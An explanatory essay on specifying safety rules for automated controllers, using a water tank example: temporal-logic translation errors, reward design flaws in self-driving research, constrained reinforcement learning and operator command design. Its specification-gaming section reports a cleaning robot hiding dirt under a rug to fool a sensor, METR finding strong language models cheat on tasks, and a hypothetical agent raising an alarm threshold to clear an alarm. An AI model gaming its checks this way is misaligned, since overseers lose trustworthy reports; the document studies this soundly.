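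Dantas and colleagues used the GRADE scale to rate the certainty of the evidence for nine main claims. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", and none received the highest. Their selection of studies also has problems. One reviewer did the original screening, and when three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten earlier papers that they judged eligible but that the original search had missed.

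Accuracy figures also depend on what a benchmark counts as correct. *ReasonSTL* compares the model's formula with a reference formula piece by piece and allows a fixed tolerance of 0.1 in thresholds and times. This is harmless for a deadline of 120 seconds. But the tank needs an inflow of at least 0.3 m³/s when the level is low, and a formula that required only 0.25 m³/s would fall within the tolerance. At full demand, the water level would then keep falling by 0.3 m a minute.

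### When later checks use the wrong formula

Suppose a translator misplaces one bracket in the tank's rule and produces

(G L ≥ 8) → F[0,120] L ≤ 7

This formula only requires the water to come down if the level is 8 m or more at every moment. If the tank starts at 6 m, the condition is false from the beginning, so the formula is true whatever happens next.

A controller could now fill the tank to 8.9 m and hold it there. Under the intended rule, this behaviour has a robustness value of −0.9 m, which is a violation. Under the mistranslated rule, the value is +2.0 m, ten times the margin of the earlier recording in which the controller brought the water down. A test report would show a comfortable pass, and an engineer could even correctly prove that the controller satisfies the mistranslated formula.

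Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance. Better tools at the later stages do not reduce it, because they would still be checking the wrong formula. They may make it worse, since a proof gives people more confidence than an informal test. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, review the safety of robots that handle objects and separate formal guarantees from statistical and experimental evidence. By that classification, the proof about the tank is a formal guarantee, but only about the formula. The evidence that the formula means what the manager wanted is somebody's reading of it, or a translator's record of past accuracy.

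### Letting the translator decline

Most translators return a formula for every sentence, including those they translate badly. Wang and colleagues add a step that either accepts the formula or withholds it so that a person can handle the doubtful cases. This step works with any translator because it uses only the instruction and the formulas the translator produces.

The step begins with a suspicion score based on two checks. The system translates the instruction into a formula several times and measures how often the results differ in meaning. It also has a language model translate the formula back into English, and a model rates how well this translation matches the original instruction. The system accepts a formula if its score is below a threshold.

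To set the threshold, the engineer needs a set of example instructions whose correct formulas are known. The system chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of wrong formulas the threshold would accept, and α is the risk the engineer will tolerate. With 99 examples and a tolerated risk of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong formulas. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected risk on new instructions then stays within α, provided that the new instructions resemble the examples. A further test screens out instructions that look unusual. In their experiments on three formal languages, the method kept to the chosen risk.

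The guarantee limits wrong accepted formulas to 5% of all instructions, including those the system declines. It does not limit the share of accepted formulas that are wrong, which is what an engineer who receives one cares about. Suppose a translator is wrong 40% of the time. If the score separated right from wrong perfectly, the system could accept 65% of the formulas and stay within the 5% limit, and about one in 13 of those accepted would be wrong. If the score were useless, the system could accept only 12.5%, and 40% of those would be wrong.

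Certifying a low risk also takes many examples. For a risk of one in 1,000, the waterworks would need at least 999 worked examples similar to its own requirements, and the threshold could not let through a single error among them. A plant with 50 safety requirements would do better to have people check each one.

### Translating back into English

An engineer can also use back-translation alone and compare the result with the original sentence. Wang and colleagues measured how well an automatic version of this check detects errors. Their score is the probability that the check rates a wrong formula as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Back-translation scored 0.634 on GPT-5.2's STL formulas, which is not much better than guessing, and 0.871 on formulas that a smaller, specially trained model wrote in a language for spatial relations.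 In both tests, a model that judged the formula without translating it back did about as well.

Back-translation can miss an error when the English it produces is as ambiguous as the original instruction. A model may translate (inlet shut) U (everyone has left) as "the inlet stays shut until everyone has left". That matches the instruction but doesn't show that the LTL formula also requires everyone to leave eventually. Greenman and colleagues had the same concern about people's answers, since someone can copy "until" from the formula without understanding it, so they also asked whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula.

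Asking the user to clarify a requirement before translating it avoids some of these problems. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes an interactive translator that does this. Without clarification, no translator could get the right formula from "if the level gets high, bring it down quickly", because the sentence doesn't give the 8 m threshold or the 120-second limit.

### Showing people behaviour

A tool could instead show operators examples of what a formula allows and ask them to accept or reject each one. They would then judge water levels and valve movements, which they understand, without having to read the formula. The follow-up by Greenman and colleagues offers some indirect support. Participants at the symposium were wrong about 8% of the time when judging whether a formula fitted a given sequence, compared with 34% when writing formulas.

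The choice of examples matters because Hurley's participants mostly drew routes that confirmed what they already believed. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could use STL's robustness value to find behaviours that only just satisfy a formula and show those to the user, but they have not tested this.

For the tank, such a search might find a case in which customers draw a steady 0.25 m³/s and the controller opens the inlet fully for 56 seconds, shuts it for 56 seconds, and repeats this all day. If the valve acts quickly, the water swings between 6.9 m and 8.3 m. Each time it passes 8 m, it is back at 7 m about a minute later, so the controller satisfies the original formula with a margin of 0.1 m. A manager at the waterworks would probably reject this at once because it would wear out the valve. The engineer would then see that the formula never required the water to stay down, and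 could change its ending to F[0,120] G[0,600] L ≤ 7, which requires the level to stay at or below 7 m for ten minutes.

A search for behaviours that only narrowly satisfy the formula would miss other faults. When the controller raised the water over the inspectors' platform, it satisfied the formula with a metre to spare. To find that case, the tool would have to show people varied behaviours, including some that pass easily, and somebody reviewing them would have to remember the inspectors.

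### Contradictions and empty rules

Software can find some faults without asking anyone. A set of formulas is contradictory if no possible recording satisfies all of them, and then no controller can comply. A formula forbids nothing if every possible recording satisfies it. The same program can test for both faults, because every recording satisfies a formula exactly when none satisfies its negation.

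*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for STL formulas with time limits. It describes efficiently checking whole sets of STL requirements for consistency as an important open problem. It also warns that people must accurately supervise language models when they translate requirements. The experiments above suggest that this is hard to do by reading alone.

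These checks work better when the software is given the domain assumptions. By itself, the formula with the misplaced bracket is not empty, since a tank that stayed above 8 m from start to finish would violate it. Once the engineer adds the assumption that the tank starts below 8 m, nothing can violate the formula, and the software can report the fault.

Rules can also conflict with physical limits. A rule that the water must fall from 8 m to 7 m within 20 seconds is logically possible, but the tank loses at most 0.03 m a second, so the fall takes at least 33 seconds. Software can detect this conflict only if it is given the tank's equation.

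A formula can pass both tests and still be wrong. The rule that keeps the inlet shut forever after an inspection is neither contradictory nor empty, because a controller can obey it by never supplying water again. An engineer could expose the fault by also requiring the inlet to open whenever the level falls to 2.5 m. After an inspection, continuing demand would eventually lower the water to that level, and the two rules would conflict.

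### Learning formulas from recordings

An engineer can collect recordings of good and bad behaviour and have software find a formula that separates them, instead of writing the formula themselves. The software usually looks for the shortest formula that fits, because many longer ones would fit the same recordings by accident.

Real recordings contain errors, and a single false reading can make good behaviour look bad. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, let the engineer state how many entries in each recording may be wrong. Suppose a recording notes at five moments whether the water is high and whether the inlet is shut, making ten entries. If one entry may be wrong, the true behaviour is one of 11 possibilities, and if two may be wrong, one of 56. The software looks for a short formula that fits at least one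 possibility for each recording, though the engineer can let it misclassify a set share of the recordings. Fahim and colleagues report that their formulas came closer to the true ones than those of an existing method. However, the engineer has to know the limit on errors in advance, and a sensor that sticks for an hour could produce more errors than any small limit allows.

Learning formulas also changes people's job from writing them to reading them. Fahim and colleagues prefer short formulas partly because people can interpret them more easily. That seems plausible, but neither Siu nor Hurley found that a specification's length significantly affected how well people judged it.

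A short formula can also fit every recording without expressing what the engineer intended. Suppose all the waterworks' good recordings start with the inlet open and show it shutting later. The company has never had an overflow, so an engineer simulates one in which the valve sticks open. The shortest formula that separates the good recordings from the simulated overflow could be F (inlet shut), "the inlet shuts at some point", which is shorter than "the water is never high". A controller could satisfy it by shutting the inlet after the pump room had flooded. Adding a simulated recording in which the inlet shuts too late would rule this formula out, but the engineer has to think of doing so.

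## Rewards and constraints for learned controllers

A controller that learns by trial and error needs a score for everything it does, not just a correct formula that an engineer can use to reject a bad recording. The designer supplies this score as a reward function. Training then finds behaviour that scores well, whether or not the designer would have wanted it.

### From a reward to a policy

Training usually takes place in a simulator and proceeds in steps. On the tank, a step might last one second. The policy reads the level and chooses a valve opening, the simulator calculates the new level, and the reward function awards points, which can be negative. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total,

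J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the points at each step. E means the average over all the runs the policy could produce, which differ because demand varies. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less.

At first, the policy acts almost at random. The learning algorithm compares the point totals that follow different actions and adjusts the policy's numerical weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. These adjustments depend only on the points, so anything the designer left out of the scoring has no effect on what the policy learns.

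The discount factor also affects safety. With γ = 0.95 and one-second steps, a penalty of 100 points that arrives in 20 seconds counts as 36, and one that arrives in two minutes counts as 0.2. The tank can overflow within 20 seconds of reaching 9 m, so a policy could still learn to prevent overflows. But a penalty for damage that takes an hour to appear would have almost no effect on what the policy learns.

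### The price of an overflow

Suppose the waterworks wants a large reserve for firefighting. It awards 1 point for each minute the water is above 8 m and subtracts 100 for each overflow, so 100 minutes above 8 m offset one overflow. One policy keeps the water above 8 m for 900 minutes a day and never causes an overflow. Another keeps it there for 1,200 minutes but causes two overflows. The second policy scores 1,000 points a day and the first scores 900, so training will favour the second even though it floods the pump room twice a day.

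The wording also contains a loophole, because the penalty for an overflow is the same however long it lasts. A policy that leaves the inlet fully open keeps the water at the rim all day. This counts as one overflow, so the policy scores 1,440 − 100 = 1,340 points, more than either of the other policies. Because the same overflow continues into the second day, there is no new penalty and the policy scores the full 1,440.

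Subtracting 100 points for every minute of overflow closes the loophole, but the reward still determines how much benefit makes up for a given harm. Every weighted sum does this through the ratio of its weights. A designer can at least calculate the tradeoff in advance. The waterworks tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, or about 526 million minutes. If the policy could gain up to one point a minute by taking risks, the penalty for an overflow would have to be about 526 million points before overflowing more often than that stopped increasing the total reward.

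### What rewards for self-driving cars implied

Few designers make that calculation. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made it for published research on cars that learn to drive. They collected all 13 papers they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six more from respected venues closer to the car industry. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study, wrote to the researchers for missing details, and then applied eight checks.

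| Check | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward gives points for a way of driving instead of its results | Points for staying near the lane centre |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from people | A crash halfway scores more than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Driving pays even with a crash every 100 km |
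| Learnable loophole | The policy earns points by behaviour that defeats the purpose | Circling to collect points for progress |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits something people care about | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | The reward counts one outcome twice | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both include damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the policy looks good | Weights that suit only the learning algorithm used in the trials |
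| Incomplete description | Nobody wrote down the full problem | An unpublished discount factor |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat the last four as warnings.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which gives extra points as hints to speed up learning. Hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Computer scientists have found safe ways to give hints, such as awarding points for getting closer to the destination and taking the same points back for moving away, so that driving in a circle earns nothing. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated its hints from the true objective or discussed whether the hints were safe.

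For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and subtracts 3 for a collision. The crash scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the parked car scores 0, so the crash ranks higher. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for this comparison, and seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash higher.

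The third check asks how often a car may crash before its reward favours leaving it parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the total score of a trip. If the collision penalty in the example is 100, this becomes 0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p is about 0.905. The car then completes 9.5 successful trips for every crash and covers 100 km per collision. With 1 point per kilometre, the distance always equals the penalty. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 km per collision therefore has to set the penalty at 500,000.

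Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does. Their estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate of sober teenagers by 37, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, but neither caveat matters much when the gap is a factor of 2,000.

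The penalties were set low because a car crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Researchers explained how they had designed the rewards in eight of the papers, and in all eight they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. The weights in those rewards therefore reflect what helped the algorithm learn, which may have little to do with how bad a collision is.

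Knox and colleagues suggest valuing every outcome in money to make the choice of weights more open. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If one overflow in 100 at the waterworks killed somebody, the deaths alone would add $116,000 to the expected cost of each overflow. Many people dislike such calculations, but an arbitrary penalty of 100 points also puts a price on the risk, and nobody can tell what that price is.

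### Whether practice has improved

The ten papers in the close study date from 2017 to 2020, and more recent work suggests that the habits persist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that current systems still typically use a weighted sum. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a "pervasive limitation" and argues that a single total reward hides trade-offs.

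*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical recent reward. It combines points for speed and progress along the lane, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final bonus or penalty for arriving, crashing or leaving the road. The lane-centre penalty, which applies even when a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, is one of the hints Knox and colleagues warned about.

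Some researchers now have language models write the reward, which saves work, but the result is usually another weighted sum, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) points out. That paper proposes training with ranked objectives instead, much like the rulebooks for self-driving cars. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps a single total but argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real traffic, and proposes one that accounts for risk. Researchers are therefore well aware of the problem, but finding out how many current rewards would still score a crash above staying parked requires a calculation for each reward.

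### Specification gaming

Exploiting the loophole in the tank's reward would be specification gaming. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, measured this behaviour in a simulation of a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells. One cell holds a bin and four hold dirt. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, up to 24, and the robot's points depend only on the sensor. Osei separately counted the dirt that reached the bin but never gave the robot that number.

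After 500 practice runs, the robot scored 23 on the sensor but had put nothing in the bin. The sensor did not reward cleaning more than covering dirt. Osei wrote one policy that always covered dirt and another that actually cleaned, and they scored 24.0 and 23.9 respectively.

Osei then trained a second robot that lost two points whenever it covered dirt or finished a run still carrying some. It also learned from 20 recorded runs of genuine cleaning. This robot covered nothing, again scored 23 on the sensor, and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the paper also reports that this robot finished the run still carrying a piece, which the penalty was also meant to prevent. The published figures for the first robot also differ by one cell, and Osei trained both robots on a single layout.

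The useful result of the experiment is that, in this small world, the rise in the sensor's count always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised acts. If a designer stopped the robot after K penalised acts, the sensor's count in any run would rise by at most K more than the number of pieces delivered. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot delivers anything, since a robot that stands still also satisfies it. The equation also holds only because Osei built the world and knew both ways to cheat in it.

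Gaming can be much less obvious than this. Knox and colleagues describe a simulated race car that earned points for staying near the middle of the track. It drove well, but it never learned the faster line through bends, because that line leaves the middle.

The strongest language models also game their tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need for it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 it estimated this length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Greater ability has not removed the problem, though METR's tasks are mainly software work, so the figures are little evidence of how often a model would cheat while running a plant.

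*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies fully trained models that exploit flaws in the tasks users give them. It uses eight test settings, five of them outside programming, because earlier benchmarks covered only a narrow set of coding tricks. An agent at the waterworks might exploit such a flaw by raising the high-level alarm's threshold from 9 m to 9.9 m when an operator tells it to clear the alarm.

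### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a weighted sum, the designer has to guess a price for harm. The main alternative in reinforcement learning lets the designer state a limit on harm instead. It builds on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system under control, which consists of the system's possible states, the available actions, the chance of each next state, and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which is a second score that counts harm, and a limit d on that cost. The problem becomes

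maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. For the tank, the reward could stay at 1 point for each minute above 8 m. The cost could be 1 for each minute above 9 m, with a limit of 5 minutes a day. Staff can judge whether 5 minutes a day is acceptable much more easily than they can judge a price in points.

The usual way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost that training adjusts automatically. In each round, training looks for a policy that maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d). It then updates the price by the rule

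λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose η is 0.1 and the price starts at zero. The first policy spends 25 minutes a day above 9 m, which is 20 over the limit, so the price rises to 2. Each minute above 9 m now earns one point and costs two. The next policy spends 10 minutes there, and the price rises to 2.5. The third spends 3 minutes, which is 2 under the limit, so the price falls to 2.3 and the policy can become a little bolder. The method still uses an exchange rate, but it works out the rate from a limit that people chose.

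*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a policy may exceed its limit during training if the penalty weight is too low, and may learn too slowly if the weight starts too high. The weight also tends to oscillate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed that the rule for updating the weight is a feedback controller with only an integral term. It responds to the accumulated past excess over the limit, so it reacts late and overshoots. They added proportional and derivative terms, which made the rule a PID controller like those used in industrial plants. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances. This reduced the oscillations in simulation, and the paper leaves real robots and safety-critical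 systems to future work.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well these methods keep to the limit. They did 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots must reach a goal, push a box or move fast without touching hazards or breaking a speed limit. They compared the simple update rule, a version of the PID rule without its derivative term, and a fixed penalty weight chosen from earlier runs, each at two limits per task. No method was best in every case, and changing only the limit often changed which method was best.

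In the published averages, cost exceeded the limit in 18 of the 48 combinations of task, limit and method, in some cases by less than half a point. The largest excess relative to the limit was in a robot navigation task with a limit of 10, where the PID rule's average cost was 27.5. The PID rule also earned more than three times the reward of the simple rule, which kept to the limit, so choosing by reward alone would have favored the controller that broke the constraint.

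### Why an average is not enough

Even a policy that meets its limit exactly may be unsafe, because the limit applies to the average over many runs. For example, a policy meets a limit of five minutes a day above 9 m if it stays below 9 m on 99 days and spends 500 minutes above it on the hundredth.

*Saute RL* (2022) measured this spread on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. Under one Lagrangian method, the average safety cost per run was 16.7, but one run in ten had a cost of 51 or more and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 64. The paper's method adds the remaining safety budget to what the controller observes, so the controller can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.2, at least 99% of runs had zero cost, and the task score fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

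A designer can also set the limit to zero. Cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the chance of any harm is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that this is the right target wherever a single violation is a catastrophe. By contrast, experiments on Safety Gymnasium commonly use a limit of 25 for a run of 1,000 steps. For a tank controller with one-second steps and a cost of 1 for each second of overflow, that limit would allow an average of 25 seconds of overflow in each run of about 17 minutes.

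The Lagrangian method handles a limit of zero badly. The penalty weight can rise but never fall, because no policy can be under the limit. A low starting weight can therefore permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the policy permanently overcautious. Wagner and colleagues propose instead that every update achieve at least 75% of the largest reduction in constraint violation available at that step, and use any remaining freedom to increase the reward. They compared this rule with ten existing methods, all with a limit of zero. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, with the task score in brackets. Runs with a violation count as zero in that score, and scores are comparable only within a column.

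| Method | Car drives in a circle | Simple robot reaches a goal | Car reaches a goal | Swimming robot keeps to a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% (7.5) | 47% (1.3) | 45% (1.2) | 57% (18) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% (11) | 79% (0.09) | 75% (0.23) | 33% (1.3) |
| CPO, which tries to keep every update within the limit | 99% (0.96) | 86% (−1.3) | 82% (−0.73) | 99% (−3.8) |
| SB-TRPO, the new method | 99% (7.5) | 68% (1.6) | 66% (1.4) | 98% (48) |

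CPO appears safest on the two goal tasks because it hardly attempted them, as its negative scores indicate. In Wagner and colleagues' videos, its car stays away from the area containing the hazards. The new method performs the tasks and is nearly always safe on the two easier ones. On the goal tasks, it still touches a hazard or breaks another rule in about a third of runs.

Relaxing the limit to 15 reduced CPO's share of clean runs on the easier tasks, from 99% to 54% for the circling car and from 99% to 0.1% for the swimming robot, because the policies used up the allowance. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a limit of 25, likewise reports that two older methods earned more reward but never found a policy that met the limit.

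Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining danger to sparse penalties. On the goal tasks, a robot receives a penalty only when it touches something, so it learns nothing from a near miss. The tank's designer can avoid this by penalizing time above 9 m, so that the policy receives a penalty while the level is still a metre short of overflowing.

All these results come from simulated robots, and controlling a water tank with one valve is a much easier problem. But Wagner and colleagues recommend safeguards during operation, such as filters that check each action, even for their own method. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even an approximate filter can greatly reduce violations during training while matching or beating the rewards of constrained methods.

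### Learning the objective from people

Both a price and a limit require the designer to write down what counts as harm. An alternative is to show people pairs of recordings, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. Most such methods assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(G(B) − G(A)))

where G is the total reward of a recording. If a manager prefers a steady water level to one that rises and falls all day in nine comparisons out of ten, the fitted totals differ by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. Training then proceeds as before, with the fitted reward in place of a hand-written one.

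The best argument for this approach is that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress towards a destination and chose the share of the route that the car completes. That term gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start, although any commuter could tell them apart. The researchers had similar trouble with passenger comfort, since a driver who brakes late can frighten passengers without endangering them. The symposium participants who studied temporal logic also made far fewer mistakes when judging sequences than when writing formulas.

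One advantage of a hand-written objective is that people can read and check it before training a controller on it. Simple arithmetic showed that seven driving rewards gave a crash a higher score than a parked car, and a regulator could repeat the calculation. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective, and they consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly for driving. Many learned rewards are also still weighted sums of quantities that a designer listed in advance, so they can omit the same things as hand-written ones. Neural networks could avoid that limitation, but they are harder to inspect.

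Learning a reward from people's preferences is particularly difficult when harm is rare. Suppose a policy that keeps a large reserve in the tank overflows it on one day in 1,000. A manager who compares recordings of single days will nearly always see this policy produce a large reserve and no flood, and will prefer it to a more cautious one. The manager answers honestly, but the reward fitted to those answers favours the dangerous policy. The designer could add simulated overflows to the comparisons and ask whether the manager would accept one overflow in exchange for a year of high reserve. But the designer would then have to think of the overflow in advance, just as when writing a penalty by hand.

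Learning from expert demonstrations has related weaknesses. According to *Balancing Progress and Safety*, it needs a large amount of high-quality data, generalises poorly and is hard to explain. A reward fitted to the waterworks' logs would also be a poor measure of how bad an overflow is, because the logs rarely show high water.

Some recent methods combine the approaches. *AED* (2025), which searches for weaknesses in driving policies, describes language models that write reward functions as program code and improve them using test results or people's preferences. An engineer can at least read the code, although it may be long. For the tank, a sensible approach would be to learn from staff how much variation in the level they will tolerate, but write the 9 m limit by hand. The preferences would then affect only choices that cannot flood the pump room, provided the controller keeps to the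 limit.

The checks for hand-written rewards also work on learned ones. An engineer can calculate the learned reward for two simulated days, one with the water steady at 6 m and another with a high reserve and an overflow. If the day with the overflow scores higher, the engineer should reject the reward, even if nobody can find the weights responsible.

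## Commands from human operators

Training settles how a controller behaves in general, but people still have to tell it what to do on a particular day. An operator at the waterworks might say "take it down to four for the inspection". A colleague in the same control room would probably understand, but a controller needs several details that the sentence leaves out.

### What a complete command contains

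| Part | Entry for the tank | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Water level | The controller takes "four" as a valve opening of 4% |
| Unit | Metres | An operator who thinks in feet types 8, meaning 2.4 m, and gets 8 m |
| Value | 4.0 | The controller has to guess how low is low enough |
| Mode | Inspection | The rules for normal filling stay in force and allow water up to 9 m |
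| Duration | From 14:00, for about 3 hours | Nobody notices that the inspection is running late |
| Conditions for stopping | The operator confirms that everyone has left | The controller refills the tank at 17:00 with people inside |
| Who may give it | The operator on shift | A visiting contractor can change the level |

The duration and the stopping condition can conflict. If three hours pass and nobody has confirmed that no one is in the tank, the controller should keep holding the water at 4 m and call the operator, rather than let water in just because the time is up.

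In a typed command, each part has its own field that accepts only one kind of entry, so software can check each part separately. During normal filling, the level field could accept numbers from 2 to 9. It would then reject 11 typed by mistake for 1.1, though it would also reject 1.1. During an inspection, the upper limit should drop to 4, because a level of 7 m, which is ordinary on most days, would be lethal to people on the platform at 4.5 m. A range check cannot catch a wrong number that is within the range, such as 3 typed instead of 4.

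### The right number in the wrong mode

The same entry can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion happens when a person believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile in eastern France, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots used one knob to tell the autopilot how to descend. In one mode the knob set an angle, and in the other it set a vertical speed. The display showed an angle of 3.3° as −3.3. It left off the last two digits of a vertical speed, so it showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as −33.

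The French inquiry could not prove what the crew had done. Its leading hypothesis was that they meant to enter an angle of 3.3° while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3° loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as the crew expected. Losing 2,400 feet, roughly the height between the start of the descent and the ridge, takes 2 minutes 44 seconds at the intended rate and 44 seconds at the faster one. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system.

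Airbus changed the display to show all four digits of vertical speed, so pilots see −3300, which is hard to mistake for −3.3. A range limit would have helped only if it depended on the phase of flight, since 3,300 feet per minute is a normal rate for an airliner descending from cruising altitude.

The waterworks would have the same design flaw if one dial set the level in metres in one mode and the inflow in tenths of a cubic metre per second in another. An operator who wanted 4 m but turned the dial to 4 in the wrong mode would get an inflow of 0.4 m³/s. If nobody was drawing water, the level would then rise from 4 m to the inspectors' platform in about 12 seconds.

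A language model can add modes that nobody designed. It may interpret "four" as a level if the conversation has been about levels, or as a valve opening if it has been about valves. The control panel doesn't show which interpretation the model is using.

### Repeating the message back

Air traffic controllers and pilots guard against misunderstandings with a procedure called read-back:

1. The controller gives an instruction to a named aircraft, such as a new altitude.
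2. The pilot repeats the instruction along with the aircraft's call sign.
3. The controller compares the repetition with what he or she said.
4. If they differ, the controller corrects the pilot, who reads the instruction back again.

The third step can fail unnoticed because a controller usually says nothing, whether they agree with the read-back or were too busy to listen to it. Nuclear plants address this problem with three-way communication. The sender addresses the receiver by name and gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. The receiver acts only after this confirmation, so the work stops if it is missing.

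In the 1990s Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, analysed recordings of American air traffic control and found read-back errors in fewer than 1% of controllers' messages. Controllers corrected many but missed others. If 1% of read-backs are wrong and controllers catch two thirds of them, one instruction in 300 has an uncorrected read-back error, or ten in a day of 3,000 instructions. Comparable counts for nuclear control rooms are scarce, so the case for the third step relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

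Both procedures catch mishearing, but they don't catch a sender who wants the wrong thing, because the sender will confirm an accurate repetition of a mistaken instruction. Repetition can also miss a mode error. If the A320's autopilot had repeated "three point three", the crew would have heard what they expected. A machine should therefore read back what it is about to do, such as "descending at 3,300 feet per minute", instead of repeating the entry. For the tank, the controller could reply "inflow 0.4 m³/s, water at the platform in 12 seconds", which few operators would confirm by accident.

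### A one-word answer in Austin

Driverless taxis now get instructions from people far from the road. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents answer requests from the cars but do not drive them, and that the software can use or reject their advice.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a road in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The road had no central divider, and Texas law required traffic to stop. The US accident investigator gives the sequence, based on video, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

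1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

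There was no crash. Investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates their findings.

US Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about remote assistance that winter, and all of them said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances.

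The assurances may be accurate without covering this case. Waymo's letter to the senator gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Software can check a path against the objects around the car, but the answer "No" contained no path to check, and the lane past the bus may well have been clear. The manoeuvre was wrong because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was the subject of the car's query.

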